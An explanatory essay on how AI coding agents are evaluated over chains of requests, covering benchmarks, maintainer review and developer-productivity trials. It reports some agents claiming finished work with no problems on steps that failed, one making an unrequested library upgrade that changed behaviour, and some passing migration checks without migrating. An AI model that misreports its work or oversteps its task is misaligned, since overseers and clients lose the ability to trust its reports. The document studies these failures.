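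When Vals AI graded the same applications five times, the average scores were fairly stable, with standard errors of one to three points. Scores changed much more when models built the applications again. One set of six applications by Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 37.6%, while five new attempts at the same six specifications averaged 19.4%. A customer who gets one application could therefore have a much better or worse experience than the model's average suggests.

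ViBench reports much higher agreement between its evaluator and experts, at 99% across 1,082 steps. The evaluator writes and runs short scripts to control the browser, which may make it more precise. But on Vibe Code Bench, people agreed with one another at most 93.6% of the time, so for a model to reach 99%, ViBench's steps must be easier to judge or its experts must have worked differently. The figure is good evidence that a browser agent can grade clear steps well, but it may not hold for other tests.

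Grading is also expensive. Krishnan put the cost at $10 to $20 per application in 2025, often more than the application cost to build. At that price, grading one of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's applications would cost at least 17 times as much as building it.

### What users can and can't notice

Testing the running application can find faults that testing its parts separately would miss. For example, the clinic's function for finding free slots and its database could each work alone, but patients would see an empty page if the two couldn't connect.

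Security is much harder to judge from the screen. Suppose a patient's appointment page has a web address ending in 41, and changing it to 42 shows another patient's appointment. A browser agent that only follows links would miss this. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) points out that such weaknesses can arise when an agent makes decisions about the whole design, including which parts of the system to trust, with little human review.

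Vibe Code Bench may even accidentally reward weak access controls. In 14.8% of the failures in its original results, the application blocked something it should have allowed, most often because of faulty database rules about who may see which records. An application that let everyone see everything would avoid these failures and would lose points only if another workflow checked that a forbidden action was impossible.

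Evaluators can write such checks. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) describes SUSVIBES, a benchmark of features that human developers first built with a security flaw and later fixed. Each feature has ordinary tests and security tests. The request doesn't mention the security risk because vibe coders usually don't know about it. The clinic's manager wouldn't think to write "patients must not be able to read each other's records by changing the web address", but would expect it.

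An application's appearance and code quality also don't directly affect its score. Krishnan noticed that most applications from the Qwen and GLM models of late 2025 had no visual styling, even when they scored about as well as more attractive ones. Zhong and colleagues found that seven of nine models did worse when extending their own applications than when extending a reference application. Hidden faults in the models' own code may explain some of that difference. A later edition, ViBench 2.0, examines sequences of requests more closely.

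Even a perfect grader can check only what somebody thought to include. Vibe Code Bench, like E2E-SWE, tests only features that are in the specification or clearly follow from it. It also has no simulated client for the model to question, unlike ReqClarifyBench. If the forty-minute first visit is missing from the clinic's specification, a site that gives every patient fifteen minutes could score 100%.

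People can judge an application better if they know what they wanted before they see it. For *FlowCheck* (2026), researchers wrote down their expectations for four web applications, then had three AI systems build and change them. They checked each version by hand and found 23 distinct failures, with at least one for every application and every AI system. The clinic's receptionist could do the same with the booking site, and would probably notice the fifteen-minute first visit within minutes.

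## Requests that arrive in sequence on the same code

Suppose the receptionist notices that the booking site gives new patients fifteen minutes, and the clinic asks for forty. One developer might have stored the length of each kind of visit in a single table, so the correction takes a minute. Another might have typed the number 15 into the booking page, the doctors' diary and the search for free slots, and would now have to find every copy. The two sites would have seemed identical to users before the request, and a benchmark that graded only the first delivery would have given them the same score.

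A poor early design causes no problems until the software has to change. To measure those problems, evaluators have to keep the code the model wrote and then ask the model to change it. They also have to keep the later requests secret, because a model that knew about them from the start would plan for them.

### How SlopCodeBench works

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 36 programming problems with a total of 196 stages, called checkpoints. The agent builds the first version in an empty folder and then extends its own code at each later checkpoint. It keeps its files but not the conversation, so it has to work out its earlier decisions from the code.

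The specifications describe only how the program should behave from the outside. One problem is a tool for searching source code.

| Checkpoint | New request |
|---|---|
| 1 | Search Python files for exact text or character patterns |
| 2 | Support JavaScript and C++ |
| 3 | Match patterns in the structure of the code |
| 4 | Add selection rules and automatic fixes |
| 5 | Support Go, Rust and Java |

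An agent that ties its first version closely to Python will have to rewrite much of it at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth.

None of the 15 models completed every checkpoint of any problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of checkpoints, or 28.1% when tests from earlier checkpoints were excluded. It passed the core tests, which cover behaviour that the specification states or shows, at 66.8% of checkpoints. So it usually got the main request right, and most of its failures involved error handling, unusual cases or earlier requirements.

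Across the models, the pass rate on the core tests fell from 64.6% at the first checkpoint to 35.5% at the last, while the average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled. This could mean that the agents' own earlier code made later changes harder, but the last request on a problem may also be harder than the first, and a bigger program takes longer to read even if it is well designed.

### Measuring how code decays

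Orlanski and colleagues also scored the code itself. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complex. It uses cyclomatic complexity (CC), which counts the independent paths through a function and is roughly one more than the number of decisions in it. If a function f has L lines of code, then

mass(f) = CC(f) × √L

erosion = (total mass of functions with CC above 10) / (total mass of all functions)

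Suppose the clinic's booking function has a complexity of 12 and 64 lines, so its mass is 12 × 8, or 96. Three smaller functions each have a complexity of 4 and 16 lines, so each has a mass of 16. Erosion is 96/144, or 0.67. Suppose the developer then adds the second branch by putting more conditions into the booking function, which grows to a complexity of 20 and 100 lines. Its mass becomes 200, and erosion rises to 200/248, or 0.81.

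The other measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as building a list by hand when one command would do.

Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. On one problem, the main function in Claude Opus 4.7's code grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. The model handled seven options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches and never moved the repeated logic into a separate function.

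To see whether people do the same, the researchers measured 473 open-source Python repositories.

| Measure | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

The averages are not a fair comparison because many of the human repositories are large, mature projects, while a small program can easily have most of its complexity in two or three functions. The researchers also report that erosion grew about five times as fast per step for agents. But an agent's step is one checkpoint, which adds a whole feature, while a human project's step is the interval between two sampled versions, which could contain any amount of work. The upward trend in the agents' own runs is better evidence of decay.

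It is less clear how much the decay matters. When Orlanski and colleagues added a prompt that listed bad habits to avoid, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21, but the model passed only 9.2% of checkpoints, down from 14.8%. If eroded code were the main reason agents fail later requests, cleaner code should have helped. The difference is only 11 checkpoints, the extra instructions may have distracted the model, and eight requests may be too few for a good design to help. Still, the result is a reason not to treat erosion as a measure of how much work future changes will take. Erosion is also easy to lower without improving the code, since splitting the clinic's original booking function into two functions of complexity 7 would reduce it to zero even if the pair were just as hard to follow.

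### Chains of requests that each take hours

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) uses much larger requests. Its benchmark has 69 chains of 5 to 15 dependent steps, with 574 steps in total, and the agent has between two and four hours for each step. In one chain, the agent writes an interpreter for the programming language Lua and then updates it from Lua 5.1 to 5.5. Other chains add features, make a library faster or move an old application to newer technology.

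The researchers took the instructions and tests for each step from existing material, such as a published standard or the original program's behaviour, so that the tests wouldn't demand things nobody asked for. An attempt succeeds only if every step gets full credit. Each model tried every chain four times, and these are the six best results.

| Model | Steps passed | Attempts that completed the chain | Chains completed at least once |
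|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.8% | 18.5% | 31.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.1% | 17.8% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 40.1% | 10.1% | 27.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 37.7% | 10.1% | 21.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36.7% | 6.9% | 15.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35.8% | 6.5% | 15.9% |

Of the 69 chains, 38 were not completed by any model. The gap between the top two models is far too small to show which is better, because the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 11.6% to 25.7%.

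Across all nine models, only 34.9% of attempts were still free of failures in the first fifth of the chain, and 9.0% in the last fifth. Some first steps are very large, such as that of a PHP interpreter, whose reference solution is about 37,000 lines long. A low completion rate therefore partly reflects how well agents build large systems from scratch, and an agent could fail at that even if it were excellent at maintenance.

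The agents rarely ran out of time. Only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the limit. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no problems. Such reports were weak evidence of success, since 57% of them came from failed steps. Runs that passed often compared their work with something independent. In one migration, GPT-6 Astra upgraded a library without being asked, which changed how the application handled two web requests. Another run made the same upgrade but reversed it after comparing the result with the original application.

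### Ten steps that each succeed 85% of the time

Suppose the clinic asks for ten changes, and the agent gets each one right 85% of the time. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. The agent could therefore score 20% on the whole chain even if the tenth change were no harder for it than the first.

But successive changes to the same code are not independent. If the first change stores every appointment in fifteen-minute slots, the mistake can also spoil the reminders, the doctors' diary and the second branch. The correct formula is

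P(all n succeed) = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where qᵢ is the chance that step i succeeds given that all the earlier steps did. An 85% success rate for single steps is compatible with very different values of q.

| Situation | Chance that all ten steps succeed |
|---|---|
| Every step succeeds 85% of the time, whatever happened before | 20% |
| The first step succeeds 85% of the time, and later steps 95% after a success and 28% after a failure | 54% |
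| Every step would succeed 85% of the time on clean code, but steps 2 to 10 succeed 75% of the time on the agent's own working code | 6% |

In the second row, the average step still succeeds about 85% of the time, but the failures are concentrated in a few projects and the rest finish without trouble. In the third row, the agent's code passes its tests but is awkward to extend. Inherited problems can therefore put the true figure above or below 20%, depending on whether the 85% was measured on steps within the chain or in separate trials on clean code.

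Failures in *Multi-step SWE* were heavily concentrated in certain attempts. If Claude Opus 5.5 had an independent 56.8% chance of passing each step, it would complete a chain of eight steps, the median length, about 1% of the time, but it completed 18.5% of its attempts. Across all models, a step passed 70.2% of the time when the previous step had passed and 14.1% of the time when it had failed.

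Failures cluster partly because later steps inherit faults from earlier code. On one task, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found that its program returned "not a number" where the documentation required zero, but accepted the result because the code from the previous step did the same. Failures would also cluster because some chains are harder and some models are weaker. Most of the tests also recheck earlier behaviour, so a single fault that the agent never repairs can make every later step fail.

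Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose a way to separate ordinary bad luck from problems that build up along the chain. Evaluators run the same agent on each step from a clean starting point, multiply the success rates to get an expected rate for the chain, and compare it with the observed rate:

horizon residual = ln(expected / observed)

For four repairs, each with an 80% chance of success on its own, the expected rate of completing all four is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If the agent completes all four only 10% of the time, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.41. A residual near zero would mean the separate results account for the failures. A positive residual shows that something about the chain made the agent do worse. Evaluators need further experiments to tell whether the cause was the code, the long record of earlier work or something else.

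Zeng, Liu and Lin plan to run their steps from clean starting points but haven't yet done so. *ChainSWE* (2026) makes a similar comparison using chains of real bug fixes in overlapping code. Peng and colleagues report that agents fixed 58.9% of its bugs when they started from a correct repository and 36.5% when they started from their own earlier changes. Of 663 failures on later bugs, 318 were on bugs that the same system had fixed from the correct repository. An agent can fail on a second try by chance, so not all of these failures come from inherited code, but chance alone is unlikely to produce a 22-point drop in the average.

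### Version histories

The histories of open-source projects are another source of dependent requests. In *SWE-Milestone*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to group the changes in seven repositories into 98 milestones, each with a single purpose, and to identify the dependencies between them. Models scored over 80% when they started each milestone from the project's own code. When they had to build on their own earlier code, the best score was 38.03%, by Claude Opus 4.6.

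These scores combine how much of the new work the agent finished with how well it avoided breaking old behaviour, so they are not chances of success and can't go into the formula above. Agents kept adding features at a steady rate, but they broke things faster than they repaired them, and eventually the accumulated faults stalled the new work too. On the clinic's site, this would look like months of good progress, then a period when every new feature failed because of an older fault.

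*RoadmapBench* (2026) also uses version histories but gives the agent all the goals for a new version at once. Its 115 tasks come from 17 repositories, and the median task changes 3,700 lines in 51 files. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 39.1% of the tasks and the weakest of thirteen models completed 5.2%, though agents often met some of the goals on tasks they failed. Each task starts from the maintainers' code and ends after one delivery, so the benchmark tests whether an agent can make a very large change but not whether it can later modify code it designed itself.

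*LongCLI-Bench* (2026) groups 20 long tasks into building from scratch, adding features, fixing bugs and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). In February 2026, the best agents passed fewer than 20% of the tasks, but that result is now too old to be much of a guide to current models.

### Seventeen products and 241 requests

The version histories come from developers, who tend to make precise requests about code. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) describes a newer edition of Replit's benchmark that is closer to the clinic's situation. Its 17 web products are modelled on widely used software and grow through 241 feature requests, or about 14 each. When a product is finished, a browser agent runs the test plans for that product, out of 544 in total, and the build passes only if every plan passes.

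The three strongest of nine models passed up to 98% of the plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65% of builds. Catasta calls this a reliability gap. Much of it comes from the number of plans per product. A product has 32 plans on average, and if each has an independent 98% chance of passing, all 32 will pass only 52% of the time. The strongest models did a little better, probably because their failures cluster in the same builds. Because every plan must pass, a small improvement on each one can greatly increase the share of builds that fully work.

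This may explain why the share of fully working builds on the eight products that Replit has published rose so sharply, from 3% to 53%, over three releases of one model family. The cost of each build fell by more than half over the same releases. With 32 independent plans, raising the chance of passing each one from 90% to 98% would raise the strict score from 3% to 52%. Customers would certainly notice the difference, but the underlying change in skill may be smaller than the strict score suggests.

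Grading errors multiply in the same way, so Replit had to validate its grading protocol with unusual care. The benchmark grades only the finished product, so a clinic site that stopped taking bookings after the sixth request and worked again after the tenth would get full credit, even though the clinic would have lost bookings in between.

### When separate requests make the work easier

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* that a client should hand over the specification in stages, although the earlier results might suggest handing it over all at once.

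FeatureLoop is a benchmark of 61 tasks in existing repositories. Twelve models received each task in three ways, with the same final tests each time.

| How the agent received the requirements | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| All at once | 40.3% |
| In stages | 51.6% |
| In stages, with reports of what had failed | 64.1% |

An agent that works in stages gets several sessions instead of one, so it has more chances to notice a mistake. Someone has also already put the requests in a sensible order, so the agent doesn't have to do that part of the planning. The tasks have at most eight stages and start from code that people designed, so the agent's own early decisions probably matter less than in SlopCodeBench.

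Even in the staged runs, 11.4% of the requirements that had been working failed at a later check. Failure reports helped less than the table might suggest, because only 15.4% of the stages that failed at first were fully correct after up to two rounds of correction.

### Migrations that never happened

Suppose the framework behind the clinic's site no longer gets security updates, and the clinic asks to have the site moved to a newer framework. Patients should notice no difference, so the old tests are still the right tests of behaviour. But the existing site already passes all of them, so an agent that changed nothing would get a perfect score.

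*SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 migrations of this kind, such as rewriting a C library in Rust. A model judge first reads the old and new code to decide whether the migration took place. The new version must then pass every fixed check that the researchers recorded from the original, an average of more than six thousand per task. Finally, six coding agents each spend an hour looking for an input on which the two versions behave differently.

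| Outcome | Runs, out of 520 |
|---|---|
| Not migrated, and failed some fixed checks | 150 |
| Not migrated, but passed every fixed check | 30 |
| Migrated, but failed some fixed checks | 252 |
| Migrated and passed every fixed check, but an agent found a difference | 60 |
| Accepted | 28 |

The 30 runs in the second row would have looked perfect on an ordinary benchmark. Some were cases of the agent doing nothing, but in five the agent had translated a C program into Rust statement by statement and kept its manual memory management, so the new version lacked the safety that was the reason for the move. A maintainer might call that a poor migration rather than a missing one. Two outside researchers agreed with the judge on 140 of 156 runs, and the judge was stricter in 14 of the 16 disagreements.

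Broken behaviour was far more common than skipped work, and the faults were often small. Four models moved a website to a new framework, and each passed all but one of its 21,769 checks. They all failed the same check because the new site used a different form of web address, which would break people's bookmarks.

### Requirements that change or go away

Most of these benchmarks only add requirements. If the clinic asks for text reminders, everything it asked for before still applies. If it raises the notice for cancellations from 24 hours to 48, the new rule replaces an old one, and some of the old tests now check for the wrong behaviour. The developer has to find and change those tests, and decide what happens to patients who booked under the old rule. If the clinic stops offering online cancellation, the developer has to remove that feature without breaking anything that depends on it.

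| Benchmark | What later requests do to earlier requirements |
|---|---|
| SlopCodeBench | Keep them all, and every earlier test must still pass |
| FeatureLoop | Keep them all |
| SWE Refactor Bench | Keep all the behaviour and replace the technology |
| Multi-step SWE | Change some of them, where a new version of a standard or project does |
| FlowCheck | Change an existing feature in the last of four stages |

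*EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark of evolving web applications, used a model judge to compare sets of follow-up requests and instructed it to favour requests that build on each other over ones that repeat or contradict each other. This makes the tests easier to write, but real clients often contradict themselves.

In Multi-step SWE, the move to Lua 5.3 introduces a separate type for whole numbers, which changes the results of some calculations, and the tests then expect the new results. Chains of version upgrades had the lowest completion rate, at 2.9% across all the models, compared with 15.0% for chains that only make code faster without changing its output. The difference could come from the changed requirements or from the starting point, because the upgrade chains start with no code and the others start from a working library.

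A new version of Lua comes with a document that lists what has changed, but the clinic's manager may just write "new patients need longer now" without saying which earlier rules this affects. The mind changer in ReqClarifyBench revises requirements in conversation, but before the agent has written any code, so the revision requires almost no rework. *FlowCheck* is closer to the clinic's case because its systems had to modify a feature in an application they had already built and reorganised, but it is a very small study.

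Removing a feature raises the same difficulty as a skipped migration, but none of the benchmarks in the table is designed around it. If the clinic decides to drop text reminders, an agent could remove the setting from the screen but leave the program that sends the messages running. Every test of the remaining features would pass, and patients would keep getting texts. To catch this, a test would have to book an appointment, move the clock forward to the reminder time and check that no message goes out.

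## Reviewers and developers working with AI-written code

A developer who read the agent's code would probably notice that the program for the clinic's abandoned text reminders was still running, even if every test passed. Some studies ask developers to judge AI-written code, and others time developers as they work with AI.

### Four maintainers and 296 patches

METR compared maintainers' decisions on AI-written pull requests with the results of SWE-bench Verified's hidden tests. It recruited four active maintainers: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx (a documentation tool) and one from pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 pull requests for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Five models wrote the pull requests, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 265 of the pull requests had passed the hidden tests.

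METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and didn't tell the maintainers where any patch came from. The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally do. They either accepted a patch or requested changes, and gave a main reason for each rejection. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which made the review a little easier on the agents.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though every one had been good enough to merge at the time. Reviewers differ in taste, and a project's standards can change. METR therefore treated 68% as the equivalent of a perfect score:

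adjusted acceptance = share of tasks with an accepted patch / 0.68

Suppose a model passes the tests on 70% of tasks and the maintainers accept its patches on 34%. Adjusting for the reviewers' inconsistency raises acceptance to 50%, which shrinks the gap from 36 points to 20. In the actual results, acceptance was on average 35 points below the automated score before this adjustment and 24 points below it after. Even with the adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

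The comparison with people is still uneven. The human patches were final versions, and most had probably been improved after a reviewer's comments, while the agents had only one attempt. METR stresses this and does not claim that the agents were incapable of passing review, since better prompts or one round of comments might have fixed many of the problems. Some maintainers may also have accepted an old human patch because they recognised it, which would make the 68% too high and the agents look worse than they were.

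The maintainers' reasons for rejection fell into three main groups, which the clinic's cancellation feature can illustrate.

| Main reason | A version for the clinic |
|---|---|
| The core function fails | The slot becomes free, but only if the patient has no other bookings |
| The patch breaks other code | Cancelling works, but the doctors' diary no longer opens |
| The code quality is poor | The patch copies the search for free slots instead of calling the existing function |

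The mix of reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude Opus 4 had barely more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but on many tasks where the older model had failed the tests, Opus 4 passed them and fell short only on code quality. The acceptance rate doesn't show this progress. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was well behind the Anthropic models, and test scores don't show these differences in quality.

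How much an objection to code quality matters depends on how the project changes later. The copied search function could cause trouble when the clinic's second branch opens. But in SlopCodeBench, cleaner code didn't pass more of the later tests, so fixing such problems may not always prevent future trouble.

METR counted any patch that failed the tests as one the maintainers would reject. To check this, METR had maintainers review 31 failing patches from 27 tasks, and they found a valid patch for only one task. That is more favourable to the tests than OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, but OpenAI had deliberately picked tasks that a strong model found hard. The test scores also rose faster than acceptance, by about 10 points a year. This trend is much weaker evidence than the gap itself, since it shrank to 4 points, with a standard error of 12, when METR kept only the models that were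 the best when released.

The gap may be wider for larger changes. In an earlier study, METR (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks whose human solutions averaged over 500 lines, compared with about 17 lines in the later review. The model passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of the patches that METR's staff then examined was ready to merge. The sample was tiny and the reviewers weren't maintainers of those projects, so the two studies can't give a reliable estimate of how the gap grows with size. Still, a longer patch probably gives a reviewer at least as many things to object to.

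### A trial in which AI slowed developers down

Researchers have to watch people work to measure how AI-written code affects them, because whether a patch is accepted doesn't show how much time it saved. A developer can save time by quickly repairing a rejected patch, or lose time by spending a morning prompting the model for one that is accepted.

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) was an early study of whether models that score higher on benchmarks help programmers more. It tested seven models, used as either autocomplete or a chat assistant, with 243 programmers. Models with higher scores made people more productive, but not in proportion to the gains in score. People's preferences for a model's suggestions didn't predict how well they performed with it. The models only suggested code for a person to use, so the results are now mostly of historical interest, but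 the finding about preferences has held up.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's first randomised trial. Sixteen experienced developers listed real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take them with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

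The trial measures the change in average task time:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI not allowed) − 1

A negative S means AI made the work faster. If the clinic's developer averaged 90 minutes per task with AI and 120 without it, S would be 90/120 − 1, or −25%.

Over 246 tasks, Becker and colleagues estimated S at +19%, meaning that tasks took longer with AI. The confidence interval runs from +2% to +39%, so the size of the slowdown is quite uncertain. The plain ratio of the averages was higher, at +34%, but the researchers adjusted for random assignment having put slightly harder tasks in the AI group, judging by the developers' own forecasts.

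The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts did no better. Economists predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning specialists predicted 38%. The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated reasonably well with the actual times, so their error was specifically about AI's effect rather than about estimating in general.

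Screen recordings show that when developers used AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. They spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up what the AI had written, and accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, so they may have mistaken easier work for faster work, although Becker and colleagues found the evidence for this unclear.

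The setting probably explains much of the slowdown. The projects were ten years old on average and had over a million lines of code, and the developers knew things about them that nobody had written down. They lost more time on the tasks they knew best. The clinic's developer would be in a similar position after the morning at the reception desk. It takes seconds to type `40` into the right table, but longer to explain to a model why new patients need forty minutes and then check that it has changed the right thing.

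AI can help more on a new project, or in code the developer has never seen. Becker and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which programmers built a basic web server 56% faster with AI. The task was small and came with tests, and the models had probably trained on many similar programs. The two results are compatible, but neither is a good estimate of how AI affects software work in general.

The trial began after most decisions about what to build had been made, so the recorded time leaves out deciding which features the project needs. Developers chose the tasks themselves and split up any they expected to take more than two hours. The recorded time covers writing and testing the code and making the changes a reviewer asked for, so it includes part of the revision that the agents in the maintainer review never got.

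### Developers who won't work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026) published the results in February. The trial covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part before.

| Trial and developers | Estimated change in task time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
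| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Taken at face value, the later results show that AI made the returning developers faster and made little difference to the new ones, though both intervals include zero. Developers had become reluctant to work without AI, so METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, but it calls its data very weak evidence of how much larger.

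More developers turned the trial down because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. One of the original participants hesitated to return because "I really like using AI!" METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by refusing. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that an AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

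Random assignment doesn't solve this problem. It makes the two groups of tasks comparable, but it applies only to tasks that developers submit. Suppose the clinic's developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. AI makes no difference to six of them and cuts the other four to 2 hours each. The full list would take 100 hours without AI and 68 with it, so the true S is −32%. If the developer keeps those four tasks out of the trial, the estimate from the remaining six is zero.

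Selection after random assignment causes a different problem by making the two groups unequal. Some developers were less likely to finish a task once they learned that they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers abandon the slowest of these tasks, the average time without AI will be too short, and AI will look less useful than it is.

Agents also made time harder to measure. A developer might start an agent on the clinic's text reminders and spend the next hour repairing the doctors' diary. Counting the full hour towards both tasks would understate the agent's benefit, while counting only the minutes spent on prompts would ignore the wait. The developers reported their own times, and some told METR they found it hard to say how long such tasks had taken.

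In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026), an outside analyst, tried to estimate how much selection could matter. TFD found a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks where the developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The developer who gained most had an estimated speed-up of 25%. Assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled the top of this range, TFD estimated an overall speed-up of 20%.

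TFD used assumptions that favoured a large effect, including the one-hour threshold, and gave no confidence intervals, so the 20% is best read as a rough guide to how large this kind of correction could be. The correction could exceed 20%, since the missing tasks could be unlike any in the data, as the 20-hour example suggests.

The argument for a much larger speed-up depends heavily on developers' beliefs, which were wrong by about 40 percentage points in the first trial. Still, turning down paid work to avoid giving up a tool is better evidence than a survey answer. The tool might be saving effort instead of time, but people rarely refuse to give up something that is no longer useful. METR seems right that late-2025 tools probably sped developers up, but its data can't show by how much.

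### A trial with AI on both sides

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published at the end of November, avoids the refusals by letting everyone use AI. Participants each had eight hours of active working time for the same task, making a language model training script run faster. METR randomly assigned each of them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6.

People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. This speed-up refers to the time people needed to reach that performance, not to how fast their final scripts ran.

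METR chose the task, so participants could not hold back the tasks best suited to AI, and none of them had to work without it. But the trial therefore compares one model with another, while a business considering AI would want a comparison with working without it. If Opus 4.6 slowed people down on this task, people using Fable 5 could be 1.8 times as fast as those using Opus 4.6 and still save less time over working without AI than that figure suggests.

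METR describes the work as a pilot, and progress on its task was unusually easy to measure, since anyone can time a script to see whether the latest change helped. The clinic's developer has no such measure during the interviews, and a model that is excellent at speeding up a script may be no better than its predecessor at noticing that somebody should ask about new patients. A trial on requirements would need to keep both the client and the task the same.

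### Tasks handed over to agents

Companies also record what happens when their staff give work to an agent. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the company's own researchers, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises the main results. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without human help an estimated 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

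The kind of task mattered as much as its length. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved watching a training run for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. For the clinic, an agent might do very well at monitoring the transfer of old bookings to the new server, where it needs to recognise and report faults, and much worse at writing the transfer program.

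Selection affects these figures too, since they cover only tasks that researchers chose to delegate. Someone who expects an agent to fail at a task may never delegate it, which would raise the success rate. As agents improve, people may give them harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement. OpenAI warns that the rise can't be attributed to capability alone, because what people delegate also changes. The records also don't measure uplift, because they include no comparable group working without agents and don't count the time people spend checking results or finishing failed attempts.

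Recorded conversations provide some of the information that a success rate omits. Researchers can use SWE-chat, the collection on which the three simulated clients in ReqClarifyBench are based, to study how developers phrase requests and respond to the results. But a recording can't show how long the same developer would have taken alone, or whether the clinic liked the result.

### Time horizons

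METR's best-known measure of progress also uses human time, but to measure the length of tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long human experts need, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model works, so a model with an eight-hour horizon might finish an eight-hour task in twenty minutes or fail it in five.

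*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026 update) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, while METR's first trial was running. The 19% slowdown found in that trial therefore describes tools from several doublings ago and may no longer hold.

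The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In an outside reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people who set the times were consistently faster or slower than typical experts, by about as much as individuals differ from each other. A horizon of 27 hours could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

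A project is also more than a long task. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. That work is closer to the start of the clinic's project, when the developer has to work out what a good result would be before anyone can check it. If finding the right requirements depends on that kind of judgement, a model could have a time horizon longer than the whole project and still build a website that doesn't meet the clinic's needs.

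In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam calculates that horizons at 80% reliability are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Shorter horizons on internal work are plausible, since that work relies on unwritten knowledge, as the work in METR's first trial did. The ratios are less convincing because they compare horizons inferred from general benchmark scores with results on tasks that researchers selected for delegation and whose length somebody had to estimate. Differences in the tasks alone could explain much of the gap, so the ratios don't show that METR's measurements are wrong for the tasks METR used.

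### Why a faster task may not mean a faster project

These studies observe different pieces of a project, and most of them begin when the work already has a clear goal.

| Study | Stages it observes | What somebody has already settled |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainer review | Review of finished code | The issue and the patch |
| METR's two developer trials | Implementation, testing and changes after review | Which task to do, and most of its requirements |
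| Fixed research task | Implementation and measurement | The goal and how to score it |
| OpenAI's delegated tasks | Single tasks, from coding to monitoring | Which task to hand over |
| Time horizons | Mostly single software tasks | The task and, usually, how to check the answer |

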